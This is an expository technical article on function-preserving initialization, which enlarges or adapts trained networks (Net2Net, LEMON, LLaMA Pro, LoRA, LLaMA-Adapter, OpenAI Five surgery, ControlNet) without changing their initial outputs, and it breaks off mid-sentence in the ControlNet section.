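# Function-preserving initialization as a safeguard when modifying trained models

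## What it means to modify a model without changing its outputs

Function-preserving initialization is a way of adding parameters to a trained neural network so that, before any further training, the enlarged network computes exactly what the original did. Engineers use it to widen or deepen a model, attach a small trainable module to a large one, or give a model a new kind of input. Some present it as a safeguard for the original model, but whether it is one depends on what needs protecting and for how long. The literature uses "preserved" for several different guarantees.

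### Networks, layers and fine-tuning

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The usual notation is f(x; θ), where x is the input, such as an image or a passage of text, and θ is the full set of parameters. To set the parameters, a training program repeatedly measures how wrong the outputs are on a batch of examples (the loss), calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly (the gradient), and shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In plain gradient descent, a parameter whose gradient is exactly zero stays where it is.

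Most networks consist of layers. A simple layer takes a list of numbers h from the previous layer, multiplies it by a weight matrix W, and applies a fixed nonlinear function φ to each entry of the result to output φ(Wh). Each entry of that output is a unit. Adding units makes a layer wider, and adding layers makes a network deeper. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, is a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which carries information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately.

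Transformer blocks also contain residual connections, which add a block's input to its output: y = F(x) + x. He, Zhang and colleagues introduced this design in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). They argued that a deep network should never have to do worse in training than a shallow one, because adding layers that pass their input through unchanged makes a trained shallow network deeper without changing its errors. In practice, training failed to find such solutions. On ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark, a plain 34-layer network had an error rate of 28.54%, against 27.94% for a plain 18-layer one. With residual connections, the 34-layer network's error rate was 25.03%, against 27.88% for the 18-layer one. Residual connections also make it easier to enlarge a network later, because a new residual block does nothing if F outputs zero.

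Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, usually on narrower data. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter. The alternative is to freeze the weights of the original model, called the base model, and train only a small set of added parameters, called an adapter. The survey *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) puts an adapter's usual size at well under 1% of the base model's parameter count.

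People add parameters to a trained model for several reasons. One is to save storage. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, adapted GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, by training thin matrices alongside its frozen weights. A hundred versions adapted this way need about 354 gigabytes, because they share one 350-gigabyte copy of GPT-3 and each adds only a 35-megabyte adapter. A hundred fully fine-tuned copies would need 35 terabytes. Another reason is to add knowledge. *LLaMA Pro* (2024) describes adding eight blocks to a 32-block language model and training only the new ones on code and mathematics. A third is to accept new kinds of input. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023), in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, attached a trainable copy of part of an image generator to the frozen original so that users could steer it with sketches or body poses.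 Finally, a team that has spent weeks training a small model may want a larger one to begin from what the small one already does, rather than start over.

### The condition, and three ways to meet it

That last aim produced the standard definition. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, start from a base model f with parameters θ and a larger network g, and look for parameters θ′ such that

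f(x; θ) = g(x; θ′) for every x.

The outputs must match for every x, including inputs that nobody has tried, so the match has to follow from the algebra of the network. Agreement on a test set is not enough. The condition applies only at the moment just before training resumes. Terms for it vary. *Masked Structural Growth for 2x Faster Language Model Pre-training* (2023) uses "function-preserving operator", *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (Painter, 2024) also uses "network morphism", and *PreFT* (2026) uses "zero-delta initialisation".

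A model small enough to write on one line shows the idea. Let the base model be y = 3x, and add a branch, meaning a new path whose output is summed with that of the original:

y = 3x + 0·r(x).

Here r can be any function that always returns a finite number, with any number of parameters. For x = 2 the output is 6, whether r(2) is 0 or 1,000. Now suppose training can adjust the zero, which we call α. The rate at which y changes with α is r(x), which in general is not zero, so the first training step can already change α. If α is 0.01 and r(2) is 50 after some training, the output for x = 2 is 6.5, even though the 3 has not changed.

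Three main constructions modify a model without changing its outputs. The first sets the new part's output weights to zero, so the part outputs zero whatever it computes internally. *AdapterTune* (2026) does this for adapters in image-recognition models, and *LLaMA Pro* does it for its extra blocks. The second multiplies the new part's output by a gate, a learned number that starts at zero, as in the one-line model. The third duplicates units and rescales their outgoing weights so that the next layer receives the same total as before.

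Duplication comes in two forms. Chen and colleagues copy an existing unit and divide its outgoing weight among the copies. If a unit has the value 4 and an outgoing weight of 6, it contributes 24 to the next layer; two copies with weights of 3 contribute 12 each. Painter adds new units in identical pairs with outgoing weights of opposite sign, so their contributions cancel. Lok (2026), in *What Does Model Growth Really Add?*, sorts the methods for enlarging models into the same three groups and observes that duplication naturally suits widening. A new residual block that adds depth needs either its gate or its output weights to be zero. Where there is no residual connection, one can insert a layer whose weight matrix is the identity matrix, as Chen and colleagues also did, provided that the nonlinear function leaves the values unchanged. For transformers, *Composable Function-preserving Expansions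 for Transformer Architectures* (2023) describes six expansions that engineers can combine freely, each enlarging a different dimension of the architecture. For each one, it gives the minimal constraint on the new parameters that keeps the function the same.

Setting both the gate and the output weights of a branch to zero for extra assurance prevents the branch from training. Suppose the branch is α·w·s(x), where α is the gate and w is the output weight. The gradient for α contains the factor w, and the gradient for w contains the factor α. If only one of them is zero, it can still change, and the rest of the branch can then train, but if both are zero, neither ever changes. Khemais (2026), in *Exact Network Surgery*, trained a small transformer with a block initialized this way for 600 steps, and the block's gradients stayed at exactly zero throughout. The loss still fell because the rest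 of the network was training, so the dead block would not have been apparent from the loss curve alone. A useful branch has to be able to leave zero, and once it does, the modified model's outputs no longer generally equal the original's.

### Four meanings of "preserved"

The plainest meaning is *identical at the start*, which requires the condition above to hold on all inputs until the first update that changes the function. Lok gives an example of how little this can imply about later behaviour. He enlarged a language model from 253 million to 857 million parameters by adding 36 blocks behind zero gates. On a test batch, the largest difference between the two models' logits, the raw scores from which a language model picks its next word, was 0.00. He then froze the original parameters and trained only the new blocks and their gates on books. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model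 predicts a text, rose from 25.9 to between 92 and 93 on the Wikipedia text that the base model had learned from.

Because the base weights are frozen, engineers can also recover the original model by removing the addition. Deleting Lok's 36 blocks restores the original model. Hu and colleagues point out that their adapter can be removed even after an engineer has merged it into the weights for speed, since subtracting the same product of matrices restores the old values. Khemais separates this kind of undoing, which is easy and exact, from the question of how much the model's function has changed in the meantime. Recoverability does not depend on a zero start, since a randomly initialized adapter attached to frozen weights can be removed just as easily. It also adds little as a safeguard, because a saved copy of the base model serves the same purpose, and it does not benefit people who use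 the model with the addition in place.

A stronger guarantee is that the modified model will always give the same outputs as the original on a stated class of inputs. *Modality-Gated Deep Adapters* (Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues, 2026) provides this guarantee for an embedding model, which turns texts and images into lists of numbers that search software can compare. Companies store these lists in bulk, and any change in the model's outputs makes the stored ones obsolete. To add audio, the team put an adapter at each of the model's 28 layers and a switch that runs the adapters only when the model is processing audio. The switch is a fixed yes-or-no rule about the input, unlike the learned gates described above. On text, images and video, the program returns the frozen layer's output before running any adapter code, so the computation is the same as the base model's however long the adapters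 have trained. When the team compared outputs on text and images with the adapters attached and removed, the largest difference was exactly zero.

Tonmoy and colleagues also start their adapters at zero, but they warn against confusing this initial identity, which "holds for all inputs and is temporary", with the guarantee the switch provides. The switch bypasses the adapters when an input contains no audio, so outputs for those inputs are permanently preserved. If a sequence includes audio, even its words go through the adapters, and the guarantee doesn't apply. They also distinguish unchanged weights from unchanged outputs. Only the outputs matter to a company with millions of stored embeddings. An ordinary LoRA adapter leaves the base model's parameters alone but runs on every input, so the deployed model's outputs change on every input.

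The remaining meaning is *within a stated distance throughout training*. It requires a measure of how much two outputs differ, a limit ε, and a guarantee that the difference between the modified model and the base model stays below ε at every training step, either on every input or on average over a stated set. Once training has begun, this difference is called drift. In the one-line model it is |α·r(x)|. Khemais derives the same form for a single gated block, whose average distance from the identity function is the size of the gate times the average size of the branch's output. This formula only measures drift. Guaranteeing a limit would require keeping the whole product small during training, and monitoring the gate alone is not enough because the branch's output can grow while the gate stays small. The modified model also does not have to start out identical to the base model, since a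 slightly perturbed model may start well within ε and stay there. A model that starts at distance zero may still exceed ε within a few hundred steps.

### What the safeguard is for

Authors who call an identical start safe often mean that it keeps training stable, mostly in the first steps. Chen and colleagues use the word this way. In some earlier methods for growing networks, the new units began with random weights, and engineers had to freeze the old units for a while so that they would not adapt to noise. A function-preserving start removes this stage, so every parameter can train from the first step. The "harmful noise" from which Zhang and colleagues want to protect their image generator also occurs at the beginning of training. *AdapterTune* lists avoiding early spikes in the loss as a benefit. *PreFT* criticises the original version of one adaptation method because its random start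 pushes the model away from its old behaviour, so the first part of training goes into recovering performance the model already had.

A model that trains smoothly on new data may still lose existing capabilities that the new data does not exercise, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They usually check for this by running the same benchmarks before and after. *LLaMA Pro* reports that after training on code and mathematics, the enlarged model scored 47.88 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, compared with 46.87 for the base model. Its score fell from 78.59 to 77.94 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and rose from 13.05 to 28.66 on HumanEval, a programming test. These scores are good evidence that general ability survived, but they are no evidence that the outputs stayed the same, because a model can reword every answer and keep its score. Preserving capabilities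 is therefore a looser requirement than the one Tonmoy and colleagues set themselves, and probably a more sensible one for most purposes.

Developers also train language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help in making a weapon. Researchers check this safety behaviour with the harmfulness rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully, according to a stated judge that may be a person or another model. Loss and capability benchmarks are poor measures of this behaviour, because the loss can fall smoothly while refusals disappear, and multiple-choice exams don't test refusal. Refusal may also depend on small differences in the output, since the first few words of a reply can determine whether the model complies. A drift that no capability benchmark would detect could therefore still affect safety.

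There are three main views on the value of function-preserving initialization. The first is that it protects the model, because training then starts from everything the model could already do. The second is that it is unnecessary, because training soon repairs the disruption from a rougher start. The third is that only limits enforced throughout training offer any protection. The disagreement is over four questions: whether the modified model is really identical at the start, given the effects of normalization layers and rounding; how far its outputs move after that; whether its safety behaviour is preserved; and what kind of test could establish that two models are equivalent, rather than merely fail to find a difference between them.

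## The case for an identical start when a network is enlarged

The original argument for an identical start was that it avoids wasting earlier training. In 2015 a team designing an image classifier might train a model for a week or a month, learn something from it, and then train a slightly larger one from random weights. Chen and colleagues proposed carrying the trained function over into each new design, and they listed three advantages of doing so exactly. First, the larger network immediately performs as well as the old one. Second, later training can only improve on the old network, "so long as each local step is an improvement". Third, it is always "safe" to optimize all the parameters.

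### Widening and deepening by hand

A network small enough to check by hand illustrates these claims. Like the one Chen and colleagues use as an illustration, it has two inputs (x₁ and x₂), two hidden units and one output. The hidden units use the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂)
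y = 5h₁ + 4h₂

For the input (2, 1), h₁ is 4, h₂ is 5, and the output is 20 + 20 = 40. Net2WiderNet, the widening half of the method, copies h₂ together with its incoming weights, so that h₃ = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂). It then halves the outgoing weight:

y = 5h₁ + 2h₂ + 2h₃

The output is now 20 + 10 + 10 = 40, as before. Without the halving it would be 60. The output is unchanged for every input, because h₃ always equals h₂ and so 2h₂ + 2h₃ equals the old 4h₂. In a real network the program picks many units to copy at random, possibly the same one several times, and divides each outgoing weight by the number of copies, including the original.

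Now suppose the new unit has random weights instead. If it outputs 6 on this input and has an outgoing weight of −3, the network's output drops from 40 to 22. If the correct answer is 40, the original network had no error on this example. With a squared-error loss, ½(y − 40)², the gradient for the weight leaving h₁ is the error times h₁. The new unit changes this gradient from 0 × 4 = 0 to −18 × 4 = −72, so the next step will compensate for the unit's noise by raising a weight that was already right.

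"Safe" meant avoiding this harm. Cascade correlation, a 1990 method for growing networks, avoided it by freezing the old units, but this prevented the old and new units from adapting to each other. An identical start avoids the harm without freezing any units.

With exact copying, though, h₂ and h₃ have the same incoming and outgoing weights, so their gradients are also the same and ordinary training never separates them. The network then has three hidden units but can compute only what two could. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is enough to separate them. Where training involves no such randomness, Chen and colleagues add a little noise to the copied weights and accept that the larger network then only approximates the old function, which falls short of the standard definition their own work set. They report that the noise usually causes a brief dip in performance,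 shorter and shallower than in earlier methods.

Net2DeeperNet, the other half, inserts a new layer whose weight matrix is the identity matrix I. The new layer still applies the nonlinear function φ, so the construction works only if applying φ a second time changes nothing: φ(Iφ(v)) = φ(v). ReLU meets this condition. It turns (4, −3) into (4, 0), and applying it again leaves (4, 0) unchanged because no negative numbers remain. The logistic sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, does not meet it, since the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5 and the sigmoid of 0.5 is about 0.62. Painter notes that tanh fails for the same reason.

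Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's values using statistics from the current batch of examples, needs extra work. Chen and colleagues ran training data through the network to estimate those statistics, then set the new layer's scale and offset to undo the rescaling. Painter points out that the result is an identity function for a specific batch.

Chen and colleagues first trained a narrow version of Inception, an image-classification network, on ImageNet. Most of its layers had 30% of the usual number of parameters. They then widened it to the standard size. The widened network came close to its final accuracy after about 3 million batches, while the same architecture trained from random weights needed roughly 2 million more to reach the same accuracy. The widened network also learned faster than one padded with random units. These results are good evidence for the first advantage,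 and for the claim that inheriting a smaller model's function did no lasting damage to accuracy.

### Enlarging a transformer without loss

Transformers are harder to widen because of LayerNorm, a normalization step that runs in every block. It takes the list of numbers at one position in the text, subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. Adding entries usually changes the mean and standard deviation, which changes the normalized values of the old entries too.

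The list (1, 3) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so normalization gives (−1, 1). If widening copies the second entry, the list becomes (1, 3, 3), and normalization gives about (−1.41, 0.71, 0.71). No single scaling factor turns −1.41 and 0.71 back into −1 and 1. Repeating the whole list to get (1, 3, 1, 3) does not change the mean or standard deviation, which is why an earlier lossless method could double a transformer's width but could not, for example, increase it from 512 to 768.

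*LEMON* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2023) preserves the result of normalization in a widened network by padding the list of values being normalized with their average. For example, (1, 3), which normalizes to (−1, 1), becomes (1, 3, 2). The mean is still 2, but the standard deviation falls from 1 to √(2/3), or about 0.816, so normalization now gives about (−1.22, 1.22, 0). Multiplying the learned scale of the old entries by 0.816 restores −1 and 1, and the extra entry stays 0. To produce the average, the method adds units to the preceding layer whose weights are the mean of the existing units' weights, which requires no training data.

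Wang and colleagues also removed the need for noise by splitting a copied unit's outgoing weight unequally. In the small network above, the weight of 4 could become 3 and 1 instead of 2 and 2. The output for (2, 1) is still 20 + 15 + 5 = 40, but the gradients flowing back to the two copies differ by a factor of three, so the copies separate as soon as training starts. To add depth, they insert each new block beside the one it came from and make its output zero, either by zeroing its last weight matrix or by giving duplicated units outgoing weights that cancel.

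Wang and colleagues tested their lossless expansion method by enlarging an image transformer from 6 blocks of width 512 to 12 blocks of width 768. The enlarged model matched one trained from scratch after 130 passes through the data instead of 300, a 56.7% reduction in training. For BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, the reductions were 25.5% and 33.2%, depending on the size of the starting model. These figures exclude the training of the small models, so they apply to a team that already has one. Part of the reduction came from a learning rate that decays faster. But when rival expansion methods were given the same schedule, the lossless method still learned fastest, which suggests that the lossless start also helped.

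*LLaMA Pro*, which trains only its eight added blocks, aims at preservation more directly. The method divides the 32 blocks of its base model, LLaMA2-7B, into eight groups of four and puts a copy of each group's top block above it. A block computes

x′ = x + Attention(Norm(x))
y = x′ + FeedForward(Norm(x′)).

The attention part of the copied block ends by multiplying its result by a matrix W_O, and the feed-forward part ends by multiplying by a matrix W₃. Because the block has no bias terms, setting both matrices to zero makes each part add zero to its input, so the block's output y equals its input x. The other copied weights keep their trained values, so W_O and W₃ receive useful gradients from the first training step.

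An earlier design instead zeroed the learned scale in the normalization step. This also gives y = x, but it prevents the scale from training in LLaMA's feed-forward part, which multiplies two transformed versions of its input together. When the input is zero, both factors are zero, so a small change in the input has no first-order effect on the product, and the gradient for the scale is zero.

The new blocks were trained on 80 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematics. The enlarged model's score also rose from 14.48 to 17.89 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 20.09 to 33.20 on MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks. CodeLLaMA-7B, which was made by training all of the same base model on 500 billion tokens, did better on code but fell to 31.12 on MMLU, almost 16 points below the base model. The two models differ in the amount and kind of training data as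 well as in method, so method alone may not explain the contrast.

*LLaMA Pro* also reports that, in answers to general questions, the enlarged model's most likely next token was the base model's most likely token 92.6% of the time, its second or third most likely 6.8% of the time, and a less likely one 0.7% of the time.

A smaller experiment on legal text isolates the effect of the identical start from other design choices. The general score below averages five language tests, and the legal score measures how well the model spots unfair terms of service.

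| Method | General score | Legal score |
|---|---|---|
| Eight new blocks, spread through the model | 56.70 | 75.11 |
| Eight new blocks, all at the top | 56.19 | 60.98 |
| Eight new blocks, all at the bottom | 29.36 | 0.81 |
| LoRA | 58.15 | 65.34 |
| Full fine-tuning | 55.01 | 70.63 |

All three block arrangements started with exactly the same function as the base model, and all kept the original weights frozen. Even so, the model with the new blocks at the bottom ended up scoring 23.12 on MMLU and 26.12 on HellaSwag, about the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. This was probably because every frozen layer above the new blocks was then working on altered input.

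### Surgery on OpenAI Five

The longest practical test of the idea was the training of OpenAI Five, a system that played the five-a-side strategy video game Dota 2 and beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes a single training run from June 2018 to April 2019. During those ten months, the game's publisher changed the rules, and the team kept adding inputs, actions and network capacity. Starting again after each change would have been too expensive, so the team altered the trained network and continued training it, a procedure they called surgery.

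They report over twenty successful surgeries. The exact number depends on how surgeries are counted, because their list of major changes has fifteen dated entries after the start, and several of these include more than one change. A companion paper, *Neural Network Surgery with Sets* (Raiman, Zhang and Dennison, 2019), gives both 18 and 20.

In the simplest cases the team required the new network to assign exactly the same probability to every action as the old one. Suppose a layer computes W₁x + B₁ and the next layer multiplies the result by W₂. To add units, Berner and colleagues set

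Ŵ₁ = [W₁; R], B̂₁ = [B₁; R], Ŵ₂ = [W₂ 0].

Here R stands for new rows of random numbers, and the semicolon means that they go below the old ones. The new units therefore compute random functions of their inputs, and the zeros in Ŵ₂ keep them from affecting the next layer. If the new rows were also zero, the new units would start identical and stay identical during training. Berner and colleagues call initializing weights to zero "a dangerous business" for this reason, and advise zeroing as few weights as possible. In the small network above, the equivalent is to add an h₃ with random incoming weights and an outgoing weight of 0 instead of −3.

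Most of the surgeries added observations, such as the time until certain creatures and power-ups would appear. Here the networks could not be the same function, because they had different inputs. But both inputs came from the same state of the game. The team could therefore require the old and new systems to act identically in every game state, s:

π̂(Ê(s)) = π(E(s)),

where E is the program that turns a game state into a list of numbers and π is the network that chooses an action. They met this condition by giving each new number a weight of zero. If the new observation is useful, its gradient moves the weight away from zero.

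In a network with about 16,000 input values, it is hard to keep track of which weight belongs to which input. Raiman and colleagues automated this by tracing every input through the network to map it to its weights, then comparing the maps from before and after a change. When they added 12 features per hero, the method carried over 98.68% of the parameters in about 38 seconds. These figures don't measure how well the network played afterward.

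The exception to exactness was the largest change. In August 2018 the team doubled the network's LSTM, a component that carries information forward through time, from 2,048 to 4,096 units. This took the whole model from about 44 million parameters to 157 million. An LSTM's units feed into one another at the next time step, and Berner and colleagues concluded that they could not separate new from old as the equation requires. Random weights would disturb the old units, while zeros would leave the new ones identical to each other. (In a textbook LSTM there seems to be a middle course: random weights from old units to new ones, and zeros only from new to old. Berner and colleagues do not discuss it.)

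The agent's developers used small random weights, which they made as large as they could without noticeably lowering the agent's TrueSkill in experiments. TrueSkill is a rating based on wins and losses, on which a difference of about 8.3 points corresponds to winning 80% of games. So for the biggest surgery, "preserved" meant that the agent still won about as often, though it may have played differently from the first move. Training continued successfully and the agent went on to beat the world champions, which shows that a sufficiently small disturbance was tolerable in at least one large project.

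Surgery also disrupted the state of training, even though it preserved the function. The team used Adam, an optimizer that sets the size of each step using running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, called moments. After surgery the moments no longer suited the new network, so the first steps could have been badly scaled. The team therefore set the learning rate to zero for several hours, which kept the weights fixed while the agent played games and the moments adjusted. The pause also let the mix of games in progress settle.

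The strongest reason to preserve the agent's behavior exactly was to avoid weakening its past versions, which it still played against. One game in five was against a past version, which kept the current agent from forgetting how to beat a variety of opponents. All the game-playing machines ran the newest code, so every stored version had to undergo the same surgery. The current agent could recover from slight damage through further training, but the stored versions were never trained again. Inexact surgery would have left them permanently weaker and lowered the quality of the whole pool. The same argument applies to any model that people modify and then use without further training.

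Some changes did not fit the framework. Removing parts of the network while keeping its function was mostly impossible, so the model kept obsolete inputs, fixed at constant values. New rules and actions also changed what counted as good play. When the team let the network decide on buyback, in which a player pays to revive a dead hero, it was at first worse than the hand-written rule it replaced. The agent then adapted its whole strategy to games full of bad buybacks, and its skill fell significantly. The team remedied this by introducing the new action in a small share of games and slowly increasing that share, lowering it again if the agent's rating dropped.

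There were also "many unsuccessful surgery attempts". The published list leaves out those the team reverted because training failed, and there is no count of them. The record shows that surgery can work repeatedly over a long run, but not how often it succeeds.

Berner and colleagues estimate that retraining after each of twenty major changes would have taken 40 months instead of 10, though they concede that they would then have made fewer changes. They also trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch using only the final version of the game and the network. Rerun took two months and about a fifth of the computation, and it won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, which had levelled off below what an agent trained from scratch could reach. The surgeries may not have caused this shortfall, because Rerun also benefited from ten months of lessons about settings. But the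 result shows that an agent can avoid a loss at every change and still end up worse than one trained from scratch. Raiman and colleagues list continuing to train after surgery "without scrambling transferred weights" as an open problem.

### Growth in recent language models

Language model developers have adopted the same methods, mainly to save computation. Motif Technologies' *Motif 2 12.7B technical report* (2025) describes an openly released model built by enlarging one with 2.6 billion parameters. The company first widened the smaller model with HyperCloning, then added layers with the *LLaMA Pro* method, and trained the result on 5.5 trillion tokens.

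HyperCloning avoids both the noise of Net2Net and its identical copies. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025), which uses it to enlarge models before teaching them new languages, gives the rule. Each weight matrix W becomes four blocks:

[W/2 + η₁, W/2 − η₁; W/2 + η₂, W/2 − η₂],

where η₁ and η₂ are random noise. The input to the layer now consists of two identical halves, so in each row the noise cancels. If the old weight is 6 and the input is 2, the old output is 12. With noise of 1, the new weights are 4 and 2, and the output is 8 + 4 = 12. With noise of 0.5 in the second row, it is 7 + 5 = 12 again.

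Motif Technologies says it widened the model "without altering the model's learned function". However, the company also installed a new attention mechanism during the same stage, and the cancellation above does not by itself show that this change preserved the function. A small mismatch would hardly matter for Motif's purposes, because the enlarged model then trains on 5.5 trillion tokens. It needs a good starting point, but nobody expects it to keep giving the small model's answers.

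Other recent work uses the term "function-preserving" loosely. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025) enlarges mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel feed-forward parts. It defines function preservation as identical output, then reports that widening changes the outputs negligibly and reduces accuracy less than adding depth does. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) uses Net2Net as its main baseline for widening and calls it approximately function-preserving. *UpLoop* (2026) grows a model by stacking copies of trained layers, which Lok counts among the methods that do not preserve the function. But it copies each layer's Adam moments along with its weights, so it keeps the part of the training state that OpenAI's team had to rebuild by running for hours at a learning rate of zero.

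The boldest claim for an identical start comes from work on continual learning, which aims to add knowledge to a model without losing any. *SCALE* (2025) presents function preservation as a way to learn new things "while ensuring that the original knowledge remains unforgotten". It widens each layer and sets the weights from the new units to the old ones to zero, so the new units cannot affect what the old ones compute. The proof holds only while those weights stay at zero and the old weights stay unchanged. Training can change either, so the zero start alone cannot ensure that nothing is forgotten.

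### "So long as each local step is an improvement"

The second advantage that Chen and colleagues claimed is the only one of the three that concerns what happens after the start, and it would be the most valuable if it held generally. The enlarged network starts with the same training loss as the base model, so if every step lowers the loss, it stays below the base model's from the first step on. A method that begins by damaging the model has no such guarantee, because later improvements may not make up for the initial damage.

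This is correct, but real training seldom meets the condition, because each step follows the gradient on one batch of examples and can raise the loss on the rest. Wang and colleagues saw this in enlarged image transformers that started with exactly the small model's function. At all three learning rates they tried, accuracy on held-out images fell immediately, during the warm-up phase when the rate was still rising. The drop was larger at higher rates, and changing the length of the warm-up made little difference.

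A lower learning rate would come closer to satisfying the condition, and Chen and colleagues recommended about a tenth of the original rate. Wang and colleagues found that models trained at lower rates stayed closer to the old model at first and reached a lower training loss, but ended up less accurate on held-out images. They therefore recommend the full rate and accept the early drop.

Even if every step were an improvement, the guarantee would cover only L. Suppose a developer enlarges a chat model and trains it on code, so that L is the average error in predicting code. Every step could lower L while the model's replies to medical questions got worse or its refusals disappeared, because L measures neither.

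Measurements fit this reading. In *LLaMA Pro*, perplexity on code fell from 9.46 to 5.25, while on two versions of a general English test it rose from 3.39 to 3.46 and from 4.13 to 4.30. These small rises are losses on material outside the training objective. *ADEPT* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the method on a newer model, Qwen3-1.7B. Training on mathematics raised the GSM8K score from 57.62 to 60.03 but lowered MMLU from 62.57 to 61.54 and its Chinese counterpart, CMMLU, from 66.86 to 63.40. Training all parameters gave only slightly worse scores on MMLU (60.07) and CMMLU (62.84).

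Their own method also begins with copied layers that output zero, so the enlarged model initially computes the same function as the original. It differs by copying only the layers whose removal least harms general ability and, within those, setting lower learning rates for the parts that matter most to that ability. With these changes, the model scored 62.62 on MMLU and 67.06 on CMMLU, about the same as before training, and 70.51 on GSM8K. Since both methods start from the same function, the difference in their results must come from where the new layers sit and how they train.

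OpenAI Five is an odder case, in which the training objective did not reflect a change in how often the agent won. The agent trained on a shaped reward, which gave credit for things like collecting resources as well as for winning. While debugging a failed surgery, a team member found that with 128 particular parameters set to zero, the agent won about 55% of games against its unaltered self. The parameters were left over from an abandoned experiment because surgery could not easily remove them. Months of training had not produced this improvement. Berner and colleagues think this is because the shaped reward was about the same with or without it.

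## The case for an identical start when a branch is added

When engineers freeze the base model and train only a branch, training cannot damage the original weights, whatever values the branch starts with, so the argument for an identical start must rest on other benefits. People who design branches claim that early training is steadier when the branch does not begin by adding noise to the base model's internal values. They also claim that when a branch contains trained weights of its own, an identical start keeps early noise from ruining them.

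### From small weights to zero weights

Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, designed adapters for BERT with cloud services in mind, where new tasks keep arriving and a full copy of the model for each would be wasteful. Their adapter takes the list of d numbers h at one position in the text, squeezes it down to m numbers, applies a nonlinear function φ, expands the result to d numbers again and adds it to h:

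h′ = h + W_up φ(W_down h).

Each adapter has 2md + d + m parameters, including biases, or 132,160 when d is 1,024 and m is 64. The team placed two adapters in every layer. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the adapted models averaged 80.0, compared with 80.4 for full fine-tuning, with only 3.6% as many trained parameters per task.

Both matrices start with small random numbers, typically around 0.01 in size. If φ leaves positive numbers unchanged and both weights are 0.01, a value of 5 becomes 5 + 0.01 × 0.01 × 5 = 5.0005. Houlsby and colleagues' statement that the original network "is unaffected when training starts" is therefore only approximately true, and under their own definition, the new function just has to resemble the old one.

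They also tested how close the resemblance has to be. They varied the standard deviation of the starting weights from 10⁻⁷ to 1 on two tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and whether a sentence is grammatical. Performance was stable below 0.01 and fell at larger values, more so on the grammar task. With weights of 1, the adapter would start by doubling the value of 5 in the example above to 10. The result supports a nearly identical start but doesn't show that an exactly identical one is better. Reducing the standard deviation from 0.01 to 10⁻⁷ makes the initial disturbance about ten billion times smaller, but it brought no visible benefit.

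An adapter of this kind adds extra layers for the computation to pass through, which slows the model down. Hu and colleagues measured the delay on GPT-2 medium, a small language model. With one short input at a time, adapters raised the time for a pass from 19.8 milliseconds to 23.9 or 25.8, depending on the design. LoRA avoids the delay by placing two thin matrices beside an existing weight matrix W:

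h = Wx + BAx.

A turns the input x into a list of r numbers, and B turns that list into one as long as h. The number r, called the rank, is small. If W has 12,288 rows and columns, as some matrices in GPT-3 do, it has about 151 million entries, while A and B at rank 2 have 49,152 in total. Because Wx and BAx are added together, engineers can merge BA into W before deployment.

A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero and h equals Wx. Hu and colleagues note this when describing the method but don't argue for it, and some later variants of LoRA start with a non-zero product. But it is easy to preserve the original output exactly here, because only one of the two matrices has to start at zero.

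### A gate inside the attention step

A zero weight is not always enough to stop a branch from affecting the output. This was a problem for *LLaMA-Adapter* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2023) because its branch works inside attention. To process a word, an attention layer scores each position in the text so far, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the positions' values. *LLaMA-Adapter* puts ten trainable vectors, called adaption prompts, in front of the text in the top 30 of LLaMA's 32 layers. The frozen model then attends to them as if they were ten extra words.

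Suppose two words have equal scores and values of 4 and 8. Each gets a weight of ½, and the output is 6. If a prompt with the same score is added, each of the three gets a weight of ⅓. A prompt value of 30 makes the output 14. Even a prompt value of 0 changes the output, to 4, because the words' weights are smaller.

The remedy is to apply softmax separately to the prompts and the words, and to multiply the prompts' weights by a gate:

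weights = [tanh(g) · softmax(prompt scores); softmax(word scores)].

The gate g starts at 0, so tanh(g) is also 0. The words keep their weights of ½ and the output is 6 again, whatever the prompt contains. If g later reaches 0.1, the prompt's weight is about 0.1 and the output is about 9. Each layer runs several attention computations in parallel, each with its own gate.

This design adds about 1.2 million parameters to a model with 7 billion, and training it on 52,000 examples of instructions and responses took less than an hour on eight processors. The formula does not require the gate to increase gradually, although *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* describes it as doing so and bringing in the adapter's influence in a controlled way. The tanh function keeps the multiplier between −1 and 1, but the prompts' values are unbounded,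 so the change the branch can make to the output is also unbounded.

### ControlNet's two zero convolutions

ControlNet has a much larger branch. Its base model, Stable Diffusion, makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little at a time. The network that removes the noise has 12 encoder blocks, a middle block and 12 decoder blocks. Zhang and colleagues freeze all 25, then make a trainable copy of the encoder and middle blocks. The copy starts with the original's weights so that it can reuse what the original learned from billions of images.

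A zero convolution joins the copy to its surroundings at each end. A 1×1 convolution takes the list of numbers at one location in the image, multiplies it by a weight matrix and adds a bias, and it does the same at every location. If the weights and biases are all zero, it outputs zero for any finite input. For a single block, the full computation is

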